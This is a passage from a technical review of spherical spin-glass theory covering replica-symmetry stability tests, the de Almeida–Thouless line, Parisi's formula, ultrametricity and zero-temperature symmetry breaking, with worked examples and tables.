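at every temperature. Replicon perturbations then leave S unchanged to second order, and the test can't decide whether the solution is a maximum. Random matrix theory settles the matter separately, since it confirms the replica-symmetric free energy. *Short-Range Vector Spin Glasses* (2026) calls this solution "marginally stable and exact". The vanishing eigenvalue also fits the unusually large fluctuations of order N^(−1/3) that Landon and Sosoe found, because no Gaussian formula with a finite variance applies there.

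For a pure model with p ≥ 3, ξ''(0) = 0. The left-hand side of the test is therefore zero at q = 0, so this solution passes at every temperature.

At any nonzero solution of a pure model, one can use the equation β²ξ'(q) = q/(1−q)² to eliminate β from the condition. Since ξ''(q) = (p−1)ξ'(q)/q,

β²ξ''(q)(1−q)² = p−1.

For p ≥ 3 the left-hand side is at least 2, above the replicon limit of 1, so every nonzero solution is unstable. For p=3, the left-hand side is 2 at the solution with q≈0.44 that takes over in F_RS at T≈0.643. This solution is stable in the longitudinal direction, where the limit is (1+q)/(1−q) ≈ 2.57, but unstable in the replicon directions. *Replica analysis of the p-spin interactions Ising spin-glass model* finds the same pattern for ±1 spins, where q=0 is the only stable replica-symmetric solution without a field.

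Mixing different values of p does not stabilise a nonzero replica-symmetric solution. In a mixed model without a field, the left-hand side at such a solution is qξ''(q)/ξ'(q), which is an average of the numbers p−1 with positive weights pγ_p²q^(p−1). It can equal 1 only if p=2 is the sole term. Crisanti and Leuzzi reach this conclusion in *The spherical 2 + p spin glass model* for models with one p=2 term and one term of higher degree. *Short-Range Vector Spin Glasses* reports a similar result for a model with short-range couplings, where any random plaquette coupling, the counterpart of the higher-p terms here, makes the replica-symmetric solution unstable throughout the ordered phase.

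An external field does help, because it adds a linear term to ξ, and for that term p−1 is zero. In the p=3 model with a field h, the condition becomes

6q² ≤ 3q² + h², or q ≤ h/√3.

For p=3 and h=1, q rises as the temperature falls and passes 0.577 at T≈0.787, below which the replica-symmetric solution is unstable. If h is at least √3, q never reaches the stability limit, even at zero temperature. For p=2, any nonzero field makes the left-hand side of the stability condition strictly less than 1. At zero temperature, the condition can also be interpreted in terms of critical points.

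### A stable solution can still be wrong

For p=3, the solution q=0 passes the replicon test at every temperature, but it cannot be correct at all of them. It predicts F = β²/2, which is 8 at β=4. But F is at most βE*, and the comparison argument in the previous section gave E* ≤ √3, so F is at most 6.93 at β=4. The replicon test does not detect this error because it uses only the second derivatives at q=0.

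The expansion compares Q only with matrices very close to it, so it can miss a better solution with some overlaps far from zero, even though S falls at first in every direction away from Q. For p=3 this happens at T≈0.829, where some overlaps jump from zero to a finite value while the replicon eigenvalue at q=0 does not change. The predicted variance of the overlap stays at 1/N, the same as for two random points on the sphere, so small fluctuations do not reveal the transition either. Crisanti and Leuzzi write that the transition "is not due to an instability" and compare it to an ordinary first-order transition, such as boiling, in which one phase gives way to another while it is still locally stable.

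The test against small departures is much better at rejecting the ansatz than at confirming it. Confirming it also requires comparing Q with distant matrices, which Parisi's formula makes possible.

### The de Almeida–Thouless line

Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless introduced the test in 1978 for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which has ±1 spins and ξ(t) = t²/2. They found that the replica-symmetric solution is stable when

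α = β² E[sech⁴(β(√q Z + h))] ≤ 1,

where Z is a standard normal variable and q solves q = E[tanh²(β(√q Z + h))]. This has the same structure as the spherical condition, with ξ'' = 1. A ±1 spin whose average is m has variance 1−m². In the replica-symmetric solution m is distributed like tanh(β(√q Z + h)), so the expectation in α is the average squared variance of a spin. It takes the place of (1−q)².

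In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model without a field, q=0 down to T=1 and α = β², so the solution becomes unstable as soon as T drops below 1. The spherical p=2 model instead stays exactly at the stability limit below its transition. At each temperature below 1, a strong enough field restores stability in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and the fields at which α=1 form the de Almeida–Thouless line.

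This was much sharper evidence than the negative entropy, which appears only at low temperatures. The line also crosses a region where the replica-symmetric solution changes smoothly, with no sign of a transition. Researchers then used the test to judge proposed replacements. Morone and colleagues report that just below T=1, the first step of Parisi's scheme, which allows two values of the overlap, reduces the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue by a factor of nine, and that later steps weaken the instability further.

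### The 2026 proof for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

Given what happens for p=3 on the sphere, one could not assume that α ≤ 1 guarantees replica symmetry. Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that replica symmetry fails wherever α > 1. In 2017 Aukosh Jagannath and Ian Tobasco proved that it holds wherever α < 1, except possibly in a bounded set of values of β and h. The exact boundary was still unproven in February 2026, when *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026) described it as a central open problem.

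In *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida–Thouless line in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model*, Lopatto (2026) proved that for every positive field, the free energy equals the replica-symmetric formula whenever α ≤ 1. Together with Toninelli's result, this makes the de Almeida–Thouless line the exact boundary of the replica-symmetric phase. Lopatto also proved that the line is a smooth curve, with exactly one field strength for each β > 1. He acknowledges that large language models helped with the paper, including by suggesting arguments.

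Lopatto's proof shows why a local test is enough in this model. Parisi's formula leads to a curve A(t), for t between 0 and 1, that meets the diagonal A=t at t=q. Replica symmetry holds if the curve lies on or above the diagonal to the left of q and on or below it to the right. The slope of the curve at q is α, so α ≤ 1 means only that the curve crosses in the right direction. To the left of q, Lopatto shows that q−A(t) is at most α(q−t), which keeps the curve on or above the diagonal when α ≤ 1. To the right, he shows that the slope never exceeds 1, so the curve stays on or below the diagonal.

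Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, gave a second proof for α < 1 that does not rely on Parisi's formula for the free energy. Their result also covers finite N. The overlap of two samples typically differs from q by order N^(−1/2), with Gaussian fluctuations whose variance diverges near the line α = 1. The replica-symmetric free energy is off by at most a constant divided by N. They also formalised the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

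### A mixed model that passes the test and fails

Jagannath and Tobasco had conjectured that a generalised version of the criterion, with ξ''(q) in place of 1, would be exact for mixed models with ±1 spins too. One direction is true, since every replica-symmetric model satisfies it. Mourrat and Schertzer (2026), in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line*, disproved the other. They add a strong term of higher degree to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model,

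ξ(t) = t²/2 + (Ct)^p/p, with p ≥ 3,

and take h=0 and β < 1. At q=0, the second derivative of the new term is zero, so the criterion gives α = β² < 1 however large C is. But without a field, replica symmetry would force q=0 and hence the annealed free energy β²ξ(1)/2, and Mourrat and Schertzer prove that the true free energy is lower when C is large.

They use a general upper bound on the free energy, but a cruder estimate also shows the effect. There are only 2^N configurations, so the maximum of H/N is at most about √(2 log 2 · ξ(1)). For p=3, C=5 and β=0.5, with Z defined as an average over configurations, the annealed free energy is 5.27. But F cannot exceed β times the maximum of H/N, and that product is at most 3.82. The criterion gives α=0.25, far inside the supposedly safe region. The curve A(t) starts below the diagonal, but the high-degree term then makes it steep enough to cross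 the diagonal.

Mourrat and Schertzer also show that the criterion can fail even when it tests the best replica-symmetric q. For large C, replica symmetry breaks down at some β_c < 1. At β_c the replica-symmetric free energy still has its only minimum at q=0, and by continuity this remains true for slightly larger β. For those β, q=0 is the best replica-symmetric solution and α is still less than 1, but replica symmetry has already failed.

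Crisanti and Leuzzi had already found the corresponding behaviour in spherical models with a p=2 term and a term of higher degree. The solution q=0 remains stable as long as the replicon condition 2β²γ_2² < 1 holds, however strong the higher-degree term is. If that term is strong enough, a solution with two overlap values replaces q=0 well before the condition fails.

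## Parisi's formula as the complete test

To check that no overlap matrix far from the replica-symmetric one is better, we need to know which matrices to compare with it. Parisi's scheme supplies them by sorting the replicas into groups and letting the overlap of two replicas depend on which groups they share.

### Blocks within blocks

In the simplest case, the n replicas form blocks of m. Two replicas in the same block have overlap q₁, and two in different blocks have a smaller overlap q₀. For n=4 and m=2 the matrix is

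| | replica 1 | replica 2 | replica 3 | replica 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replica 1 | 1 | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| replica 2 | q₁ | 1 | q₀ | q₀ |
| replica 3 | q₀ | q₀ | 1 | q₁ |
| replica 4 | q₀ | q₀ | q₁ | 1 |

Exchanging replicas 2 and 3 turns this matrix into a different one with the same action S. There are three ways to pair off four replicas, so there are three such matrices, and none of them is unchanged by every permutation of the replicas.

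With blocks of size m, each replica has m−1 partners in its own block and n−m outside it, so a fraction (n−m)/(n−1) of all pairs have the smaller overlap, q₀. This fraction tends to m as n tends to zero. So m, which started as a whole number of replicas, becomes the probability that two replicas have overlap q₀, and must lie between 0 and 1.

Parisi then divided each block into smaller blocks with a larger overlap, and repeated the process. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* describes the general version, with k steps and k+1 values of the overlap. As before, counting pairs converts the block sizes into cumulative probabilities x(q), the fraction of pairs whose overlap is at most q. With finitely many levels, x is a step function that rises at each value of the overlap. With enough levels, such functions can approximate the cumulative distribution function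 x(q) = μ([0,q]) of any probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1. The unknown is now the whole distribution μ, and the replica-symmetric ansatz is the case in which μ is concentrated at a single point.

### Ultrametricity

Take any three replicas from a matrix of this kind. If two of them share a small block and the third lies outside it, the third has the same overlap with both. The two smallest of the three overlaps are therefore always equal, which one can write as

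R₁₂ ≥ min(R₁₃, R₂₃)

for every way of labelling the three. This property is called ultrametricity. In terms of distances, the two longest sides of every triangle have the same length. Family trees have the same structure: two siblings are equally closely related to any cousin.

Points on a sphere do not have to obey this rule. For example, three points can have overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which the rule forbids, though it allows 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. In the 1980s Mézard, Parisi, Sourlas, Toulouse and Virasoro concluded from Parisi's solution that samples from the Gibbs measure should be ultrametric, but this remained a conjecture for more than twenty-five years.

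The proof starts from the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities, which describe how an additional sample overlaps with existing ones. Given n samples, the new sample's overlap with sample 1 is an independent draw from the overlap distribution with probability 1/n. For each of the other n−1 samples, there is also a probability of 1/n that the new overlap equals that sample's overlap with sample 1. These identities hold for large N if one adds a small random perturbation to H, too weak to change the limiting free energy.

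Panchenko (2011) proved in *The Parisi ultrametricity conjecture* that the identities force the samples to be ultrametric. Earlier proofs had required the overlap to take only finitely many values. According to *Introduction to the SK model* (2014), people had thought of the identities and ultrametricity as complementary properties before it turned out that the identities imply ultrametricity.

The last step of the argument rules out three samples with overlap 0.3 between samples 1 and 2, 0.5 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3. Panchenko shows that if such samples could occur, one could replace each with a group of as many points as one likes, with the same overlaps between groups and overlaps of at most 0.7 within each group. In units of N, the average of a large group has squared length at most about 0.7. The averages of groups 2 and 3 have overlap 0.7, so the squared distance between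 them is at most about 0.7 + 0.7 − 2×0.7 = 0. They nearly coincide, so the average of group 1 cannot have overlap 0.3 with one and 0.5 with the other.

*Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) shows that, given the distribution of a single overlap, the two properties together determine the joint distribution of the overlaps among any number of samples. Suppose the overlap of two samples is 0 or 0.8 with probability ½ each. If R₁₂ is 0.8, then R₁₃ copies it with probability ½ and is otherwise a fresh draw, so R₁₃ is also 0.8 with probability ¾. When both are 0.8, ultrametricity forces R₂₃ to be 0.8 too, so all three overlaps are 0.8 with probability ½ × ¾ = 0.375. Similar steps show that all three are 0 with probability 0.25 and exactly one is 0.8 with probability 0.375. Ultrametricity rules out two overlaps of 0.8 and one of 0, which would have probability 0.375 if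 the three overlaps were independent.

### The Crisanti–Sommers functional

For the sphere, Crisanti and Sommers found an explicit expression for the free energy that belongs to a given μ. Define

x̂(q) = ∫_q^1 x(s) ds,

and choose any number q̂ < 1 such that μ has no mass above q̂. The expression is

P(μ) = ½[β² ∫_0^1 ξ'(q)x(q) dq + ∫_0^q̂ dq/x̂(q) + log(1−q̂)],

and Parisi's formula for the sphere is

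F(β) = min P(μ) over all such distributions μ.

The first term comes from the covariance of H. Integrating by parts turns its integral into ξ(1) minus the average of ξ(q) under μ, which is the limit of (1/n) Σ ξ(Q_ab) as n goes to zero. The other two terms come from the volume, and their sum is the limit of (1/n) log det Q. The values of x̂ at the steps of the staircase are the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. With two overlaps, 0 and q₁, the eigenvalues are 1−q₁ and 1−q₁+mq₁, which equal x̂(q₁) and x̂(0) respectively. Above q̂ the function x̂(q) is 1−q, so the integral of 1/x̂ would diverge if it ran to 1. The logarithm replaces that part, and any valid q̂ gives the same total.

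Now put all the mass at a single q. Then x is 0 below q and 1 above it, and the first integral is ξ(1) − ξ(q). Below q, x̂ has the constant value 1−q. Choosing q̂ = q makes the second integral q/(1−q), and the result is

P = ½[β²(ξ(1) − ξ(q)) + q/(1−q) + log(1−q)],

the replica-symmetric free energy F_RS(q).

The functional P is convex in μ, because x and x̂ depend linearly on μ and 1/x̂ is a convex function of x̂. It has only one minimiser, the Parisi measure. Huang and Sellke (2023) explain in *A Constructive Proof of the Spherical Parisi Formula* that the Parisi measure is also the distribution of the overlap between two samples for mixtures with enough terms of both even and odd degree, and for all other mixtures after a small perturbation.

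The pure p=2 model shows why the perturbation matters. Below the transition, its Parisi measure is a single point at q = 1−T/√2, while the overlap of two samples is q or −q. Panchenko and Talagrand (2007) proved in *On the Overlap in the Multiple Spherical SK Models* that two copies of this system can be constrained to any overlap between −q and q without lowering their limiting free energy. Overlaps strictly between these values still have vanishing probability, but that probability does not fall exponentially in N, and only an exponential fall would lower the limiting free energy.

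### An upper bound by interpolation

Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that the free energy has a limit. The same year, Guerra, in *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model*, compared it with Parisi's formula by changing H gradually into something much simpler. The replica-symmetric case already contains the main idea. Choose a solution q of the replica-symmetric equation and set

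H_t(x) = √t H(x) + √(1−t) √ξ'(q) Σ g_i x_i,

where the g_i are independent standard normal variables. At t=1 this is H. At t=0 it is a random linear function, whose free energy one can calculate exactly. Write R for the overlap of two samples from the Gibbs measure of H_t, and ⟨·⟩ for the average over the samples and the randomness. A standard formula for Gaussian variables gives the rate at which the free energy changes with t,

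½β²[ξ(1) − ⟨ξ(R)⟩ − ξ'(q)(1−⟨R⟩)].

Integrating from t=0 to t=1 and adding the free energy of the linear function gives

F = F_RS(q) − ½β² ∫_0^1 ⟨ξ(R) − ξ(q) − ξ'(q)(R−q)⟩ dt

for large N. The quantity inside the average is the height of ξ(R) above the tangent line to ξ at q. If ξ is convex, it is never negative, so F_RS(q) is at least as large as the true free energy. For p=2 it equals (R−q)², and the error of the replica-symmetric formula is an average of the overlap's squared deviation from q. The bound also explains the rule that one should minimise over q, since every candidate lies above the true value and the lowest is the closest.

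Guerra extended this to any μ with finitely many values. He uses a separate random linear function for each level of blocks and averages over them one level at a time. The error is again a sum of non-negative overlap fluctuations, so F is at most P(μ) for every μ. His paper treats ±1 spins. Franz and Tria give the calculation for the spherical p-spin model in *A note on the Guerra and Talagrand theorems*.

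Odd p causes a complication because t³, for example, is not convex for negative t. For p=3, the height of R³ above its tangent line at q is (R−q)²(R+2q), which is negative when R is less than −2q. Talagrand's positivity principle states that overlaps cannot be negative in the limit if the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities hold. This removes the problem because ξ is always convex between 0 and 1.

### The matching lower bound

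With only an upper bound, the true free energy could still be lower than any value in Parisi's scheme. Talagrand (2006) ruled this out for even mixtures, both on the sphere and for ±1 spins. Following Franz and Tria's account, let Δ(t) be the gap between Parisi's value and the true free energy along Guerra's interpolation, with the best choice of μ. The gap is zero at t=0, and Talagrand showed that, up to any fixed t₀ < 1, its growth rate is at most a constant times Δ(t). It therefore stays at zero for all t < 1 and, by continuity, at t=1.

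The hard part is bounding the growth rate, which requires proving that two samples from the interpolated system almost never have an overlap other than the predicted ones, unless Δ is already large. Talagrand proved this by fixing the overlap of two coupled copies and bounding their joint free energy with another interpolation. For the spherical p-spin model, Franz and Tria reduce this step to an explicit variational problem and solve it numerically.

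Chen (2012) proved the formula for all spherical mixtures, including p=3, in *The Aizenman-Sims-Starr scheme and Parisi formula for mixed p-spin spherical models*. He compared a system of N+M coordinates with one of N. If each batch of M additional coordinates raises the average of log Z by at least Mc, the free energy is at least c. This increase depends on the smaller system only through the overlaps of its samples. By Panchenko's theorem those overlaps are ultrametric, so the distribution of a single overlap determines the increase. For large M, the increase per coordinate is the Parisi value of some distribution, which is at least the minimum over all distributions.

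Michael Aizenman, Robert Sims and Shannon Starr had introduced this comparison for ±1 spins, where a new coordinate does not restrict the old ones. On a sphere, a large new coordinate leaves less squared length for the rest. Chen overcame this difficulty by using the fact that any fixed number of coordinates of a random point on a very high-dimensional sphere behave almost like independent standard normal variables.

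Huang and Sellke's proof of the lower bound constructs the points that Parisi's scheme predicts. Starting from the minimising μ, they build a tree inside the sphere, one layer at a time. A point at a layer with overlap q has squared length qN, and the steps from it to the next layer are nearly at right angles to the point and to each other. Each point can have exponentially many successors. Every end point of the tree has a region of the sphere around it whose free energy matches that of the whole sphere to leading order. The proof does not use Chen's comparison of system sizes, and it needs interpolation bounds only for distributions with at most two overlap values.

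### The exact criterion without a field

With the formula proved, one can test the replica-symmetric solution against every distribution, including those far from it. Suppose there is no external field and all the mass of μ is at 0. If a small mass ε is moved to some s between 0 and 1, x falls from 1 to 1−ε below s and stays at 1 above it.

This lowers the covariance part of P by ½εβ²ξ(s). It also lowers x̂(q) from 1−q to 1−q−ε(s−q) for q below s, which raises the volume part by

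½ε ∫_0^s (s−q)/(1−q)² dq = ½ε[−s − log(1−s)].

The total change in P is therefore −½ε·f(s), where

f(s) = β²ξ(s) + log(1−s) + s.

If f(s) is positive for some s, moving mass there lowers P, and the solution q=0 cannot be correct. If f(s) is never positive, no small transfer of mass lowers P, even when the mass goes to many places at once, because to first order the separate changes add up. Since P is convex, a distribution that no small transfer improves is the minimiser. The solution q=0 is therefore exact if and only if

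β²ξ(s) + log(1−s) + s ≤ 0 for every s in [0,1).

The criterion comes from Talagrand's work on the spherical formula. Huang, Montanari and Pham (2026) use a strict version of it to define the phase they study in *Approximating the Gibbs Measure of Spherical Spin Glasses*.

For small s, log(1−s)+s is close to −s²/2, and ξ(s) is close to ½ξ''(0)s². Hence

f(s) ≈ ½[β²ξ''(0) − 1]s².

Requiring f''(0) ≤ 0 gives β²ξ''(0) ≤ 1, the replicon condition at q=0. This local test depends only on the curvature of f at the origin, while the full criterion depends on the whole graph of f.

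In the pure p=2 model the criterion fails below T=√2, but the Parisi measure then moves to another single point, so the model remains replica symmetric. This cannot happen in any other model without a field, because the nonzero replica-symmetric solutions all violate the replicon condition, so the inequality is an exact criterion for replica symmetry in those models. No criterion this simple is available for ±1 spins, where evaluating Parisi's functional requires solving a partial differential equation. Mourrat and Schertzer describe finding the exact replica-symmetric region for ±1 spins as a fundamental problem.

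### The p=3 model

For p=3 the criterion becomes

β² ≤ [−log(1−s) − s]/s³ for every s in (0,1).

Each s therefore sets its own limit on β:

| Overlap s | Largest β allowed | Corresponding T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.315 | 0.432 |
| 0.3 | 1.449 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 1.243 | 0.804 |
| 0.645 | 1.207 | 0.829 |
| 0.8 | 1.257 | 0.795 |
| 0.95 | 1.545 | 0.647 |

The limit on β is strictest at s≈0.645, so replica symmetry holds up to β≈1.207 (T≈0.829) and fails at lower temperatures. Overlaps near zero barely restrict β, since the limit goes to infinity as s approaches zero. At β=1.3, f is negative up to s≈0.42 and positive from there to about 0.85. Near the origin, −s²/2 always outweighs β²s³, which is why the replicon test misses the failure.

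At the transition, f touches zero at its second maximum, so both f and its slope vanish there. For a pure model this gives

s²/(p(1−s)) + s + log(1−s) = 0 and T² = p·s^(p−2)·(1−s).

Barrat's replica formula for the transition reduces to the same two equations after the change of units, with his y equal to 1−s. The equations give s≈0.80 and T≈0.711 for p=4, and s≈0.96 and T≈0.543 for p=10. As p grows, the second value of the overlap appears at a lower temperature and is closer to 1.

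Some simpler conditions also guarantee replica symmetry, but they cover only part of the replica-symmetric phase. Comparing E[Z²] with (E[Z])² proves that the annealed free energy is correct if β²ξ(s) + ½ log(1−s²) ≤ 0 for every s. For p=3 this holds only up to β≈0.989. Huang and Sellke extend the method to the whole phase by restricting the calculation to typical points, which removes the rare contributions that inflate E[Z²]. Huang, Montanari and Pham discuss another sufficient condition, β²ξ''(s) < 1/(1−s)² for every s. This applies the replicon inequality at every overlap instead of only at the solution, and integrating it twice gives the exact criterion. For p=3 it holds up to β≈1.061.

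### The criterion with a field

Huang and Sellke also give the condition for a general μ, which covers models with a field. Include the field's linear term in ξ and define

f(s) = β²ξ(s) − ∫_0^s (s−u)/x̂(u)² du.

Then μ is the Parisi measure if and only if all its mass lies where f is largest. For a point mass at q, this means f must have its global maximum at s=q. Setting f′(q)=0 gives the replica-symmetric equation for q, and requiring f″(q)≤0 gives the replicon condition.

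The two tests still give different results in a weak field. For p=3 and h=0.3, the replicon condition holds down to T≈0.843. But at T=0.90, f already has a second maximum near s=0.53 that is about as high as the one at q≈0.13. Just below that temperature, the replica-symmetric solution is wrong even though the left-hand side of the replicon condition is only about 0.74. *Beyond Ising SK* (2022) reports Crisanti and Sommers' general result that, for p>2, symmetry breaking sets in with a jump below a critical field and continuously above it.

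### Why negative entropy gives no warning

Entropy can be negative on the sphere because it is the logarithm of a volume, which can be arbitrarily small. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model it cannot be negative, because it is in effect the logarithm of a number of configurations, which is at least 1. With the uniform distribution on the sphere as the reference, the entropy per coordinate is F − βF'(β), where F' is the derivative with respect to β. For a pure model with q=0 this equals −β²/2, which is negative at every finite temperature, including those where q=0 is exact. For p=3 and β=1, for example, the correct value is −½, which means that the samples occupy about e^(−N/2) of the sphere.

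The height of the samples does lead to a contradiction. In a pure model with q=0 it is βN, which for p=3 exceeds the maximum of H once β is above about 1.657. The Gaussian formula behind Guerra's bound gives the average height for any distribution of overlaps as

βN[ξ(1) − ⟨ξ(R)⟩],

where R is again the overlap of two samples. Since this cannot exceed the maximum of H, the formula also shows how similar the samples must be. For p=3 and β=4, the average of R³ has to be at least 1 − 1.657/4 ≈ 0.59.

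For β between about 1.207 and 1.657, a typical landscape has points at height βN, but they take up much less of the sphere than the annealed calculation assumes. In this range, only the comparison with other distributions reveals the error.

At β=2, the solution q=0 gives a free energy of 2 and a typical height of 2N, which is impossible because it exceeds the maximum height. Minimising P puts 43% of the mass at overlap 0 and 57% at about 0.81. This lowers the free energy to about 1.775 and the typical height to about 1.40N, which is below the maximum.

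## The forms that symmetry breaking takes on the sphere

For p=3 at β=2, the Parisi measure has two overlap values, 0 and about 0.81. For other mixtures, it can have three or four values, or a continuous range. These cases are easiest to compare at zero temperature, where Parisi's formula becomes a problem about the shape of a curve and gives the maximum E* directly.

### The formula at zero temperature

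As β grows, nearly all pairs of samples have overlaps close to 1, so the Parisi measure of every model tends to a point mass at 1. The mass at lower overlaps shrinks like 1/β, but it still affects E*, because the covariance term of P has a factor of β² and computing E* divides by β only once. To keep track of this mass, Chen and Sen multiply the distribution function x by β before taking the limit. Jagannath and Tobasco (2016), in *Low Temperature Asymptotics in Spherical Mean Field Spin Glasses*, independently found an equivalent and especially compact formula.

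Let φ(t) be the limit of βx̂(t), where x̂(t) is the integral of x from t to 1. The slope of φ is minus the limit of βx(t). Since x is never negative and never decreases, φ is a positive, concave curve that never rises. In P(μ)/β, an integration by parts turns the covariance term into ½∫ξ''(t)·βx̂(t)dt, and the logarithm vanishes in the limit. Without a field, this leaves

E* = min over φ of ½ ∫_0^1 [ξ''(t)φ(t) + 1/φ(t)] dt.

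A field h adds ½h²φ(0).

The shape of the minimising φ determines the form of symmetry breaking. A horizontal line φ=u gives ½[ξ'(1)u + 1/u], whose minimum is the replica-symmetric value √ξ'(1). A downward-sloping straight line corresponds to one-step breaking, with overlaps 0 and 1. Each kink at t between 0 and 1 adds t to the overlaps, so k straight pieces correspond to k-step breaking. Where φ is curved, the overlap takes a continuous range of values.

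Any allowed φ gives an upper bound on E*. Jagannath and Tobasco also found a matching family of lower bounds. Take a convex curve η that lies on or above ξ between 0 and 1, with η'(0)=0 and η(1)=ξ(1). Two integrations by parts show that replacing ξ'' by η'' in the formula cannot increase the integral, whatever φ is. Since η''φ + 1/φ is at least 2√η'', it follows that

E* ≥ ∫_0^1 √η''(t) dt,

and the best η gives equality. At the optimum φ = 1/√η'', and φ can bend only where η touches ξ. One can therefore check a proposed solution by computing η from φ and seeing whether it stays above ξ.

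### One-step breaking in the pure p=3 model

For a sloping line φ(t) = Δ + c(1−t), one can do the integrals exactly. With y = Δ/c and ξ(t)=t³, the expression to minimise is

½[c(1+3y) + (1/c) log(1+1/y)].

The best c makes the two terms equal, so

E* = min over y of √((1+3y)·log(1+1/y)).

The minimum is at y≈0.55, where c≈0.625, Δ≈0.344 and E*≈1.657. As y goes to infinity, the line becomes flat and the expression tends to the replica-symmetric value √3≈1.732. For large y the quantity under the root is about 3 − 1/(2y), so even a slight slope gives a lower value than the flat line.

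We integrate η'' = 1/φ² twice to rule out every other shape. The resulting curve touches t³ at 0 and 1 and lies above it in between. At t=0.5, it is about 0.171, compared with 0.125 for t³. The lower bound is therefore also 1.657. Chen and Sen proved that every pure model with p≥3 has one-step breaking at zero temperature, and that the formula holds with p in place of 3.

| p | Best y | E* | Replica-symmetric value √p |
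|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.550 | 1.657 | 1.732 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 1.794 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 2.135 | 3.162 |

For p=2, the flat line is optimal because any slope raises the value. In any other model without a field, a slight slope lowers the value, because the first correction under the root is −½Σ(p−2)γ_p²/y. Replica symmetry therefore overestimates the maximum of every spherical model without a field except p=2. The error grows from 4.5% at p=3 to 48% at p=10.

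### Clusters around the best points

The numbers c and Δ also describe samples at low temperature. For large β, two samples have overlap 0 with probability about c/β, and otherwise have overlap about 1−Δ/β. In the p=3 model at β=20, about 3% of pairs are nearly orthogonal and the rest have overlap about 0.98.

Subag describes where samples from the Gibbs measure lie in the pure models, and in mixed models close enough to them. At large β, the measure concentrates on thin bands of the sphere. Each band is centred on a point m inside the sphere, with squared length qN, which is one of the highest critical points of H on the sphere of radius √(qN). The band consists of the points x on the original sphere with x·m/N close to q. Two samples from the same band have overlap q, as under replica symmetry. The centres of different bands are nearly orthogonal, and samples from different bands have overlap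 near 0.

In the one-step picture, the number of clusters whose best point lies a distance u below the maximum of H grows like e^(cu), with the same c≈0.625 and with u measured in H, not H/N. Ten units further down, there are about 520 times as many clusters, but at β=20 each has a Gibbs weight smaller by a factor of e^200. Two samples therefore usually come from the same cluster, even though a huge number of clusters have almost the same H/N.

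Large drops in H separate the clusters. On a continuous path from one near-maximal point to another that is nearly orthogonal to it, the overlap with the starting point must take every value between 1 and nearly 0. In a one-step model, no two near-maximal points have an overlap of, say, 0.5, so H must fall by an amount proportional to N along the path. Auffinger and Zeng (2018), in *Existence of two-step replica symmetry breaking for the spherical mixed p-spin glass*, note that this was already known for the pure models and extend it to a class of two-step models.

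A strong external field produces a very different landscape. *On the energy landscape of spherical spin glasses* (2017) shows that, for even mixtures, any two near-maximal points must lie close together if the field is strong enough to make the model replica symmetric at zero temperature.

### When the overlap takes a continuous range of values

At each t, ξ''φ + 1/φ is at least 2√ξ'', with equality only if φ = 1/√ξ''. Hence every mixture without a field satisfies

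E* ≥ ∫_0^1 √ξ''(t) dt,

and equality holds exactly when 1/√ξ'' is an allowed curve. It is positive and never rises, so the only remaining condition is concavity. This is Chen and Sen's criterion: if ξ''(t)^(−1/2) is concave on (0,1] and the model is not replica symmetric, it has full RSB at zero temperature and

E* = ∫_0^1 √ξ''(t) dt.

Under full RSB, the maximum energy per spin equals ∫₀¹√ξ''(t) dt, and efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to it. For p=3 the integral is 1.633, below the true maximum of 1.657, because φ must be concave and 1/√(6t) is convex.

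Full RSB without a field requires a p=2 term. If the lowest degree in the mixture is 3 or more, then ξ''(0)=0 and 1/√ξ'' diverges at t=0, but no allowed φ diverges there.

Consider a mixture of degrees 2 and 4,

ξ(t) = a·t² + (1−a)·t⁴, with ξ''(t) = 2a + 12(1−a)t².

The second derivative of ξ''^(−1/2) has the same sign as 24(1−a)t² − 2a. This is negative or zero on the whole interval if it is so at t=1, which requires 24(1−a) ≤ 2a, or a ≥ 12/13 ≈ 0.923. A mixture with a=0.95 therefore has full RSB, and its maximum is

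E* = ∫_0^1 √(1.9 + 0.6t²) dt ≈ 1.44785.

The replica-symmetric value is √2.1 ≈ 1.44914, too high by less than 0.1%. A simulation that measured only the best value of H/N could easily miss this difference. The best one-step value is even closer, as the table shows.

| a | Overlaps at zero temperature | Replica-symmetric value | Best one-step value | E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1.73205 | 1.65700 | 1.65700 |
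| 0.8 | 0 to about 0.33, and 1 | 1.54919 | 1.53290 | 1.53278 |
| 0.95 | all values from 0 to 1 | 1.44914 | 1.44790 | 1.44785 |

In this family, the energy alone is a poor guide to how the near-maximal points are arranged. The one-step value depends on the mixture only through ξ(1) and ξ'(1). The model with a=0.5 and the pure p=3 model both have ξ(1)=1 and ξ'(1)=3, so their maxima are exactly the same. At a=0.8, E* agrees with ∫√ξ'' to five decimal places, even though overlaps between 0.33 and 1 are missing from the Parisi measure.

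The difference is much clearer in the overlaps. When ξ''^(−1/2) is concave, full RSB sets in below T = √ξ''(0), which is 1.378 for a=0.95. The Parisi measure then covers the interval from 0 to the q that solves β(1−q)√ξ''(q) = 1, with an additional point mass at q. At T=0.5, q≈0.66. About 94% of pairs have this overlap, and the other 6% are spread over all the values below it. (Since H is even in this model, all these overlaps are up to sign.) The replica-symmetric ansatz predicts an overlap of 0.645 for every pair, which is close to the typical value but misses the hierarchy of clusters within clusters.

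On the whole interval, β²ξ''(t)x̂(t)² = 1, which is the replicon condition as an equality, with x̂(t) in place of 1−q. The solution is therefore at the edge of stability at every overlap it contains, just as the p=2 solution is at its single overlap.

### Mixtures with gaps in the range of overlaps

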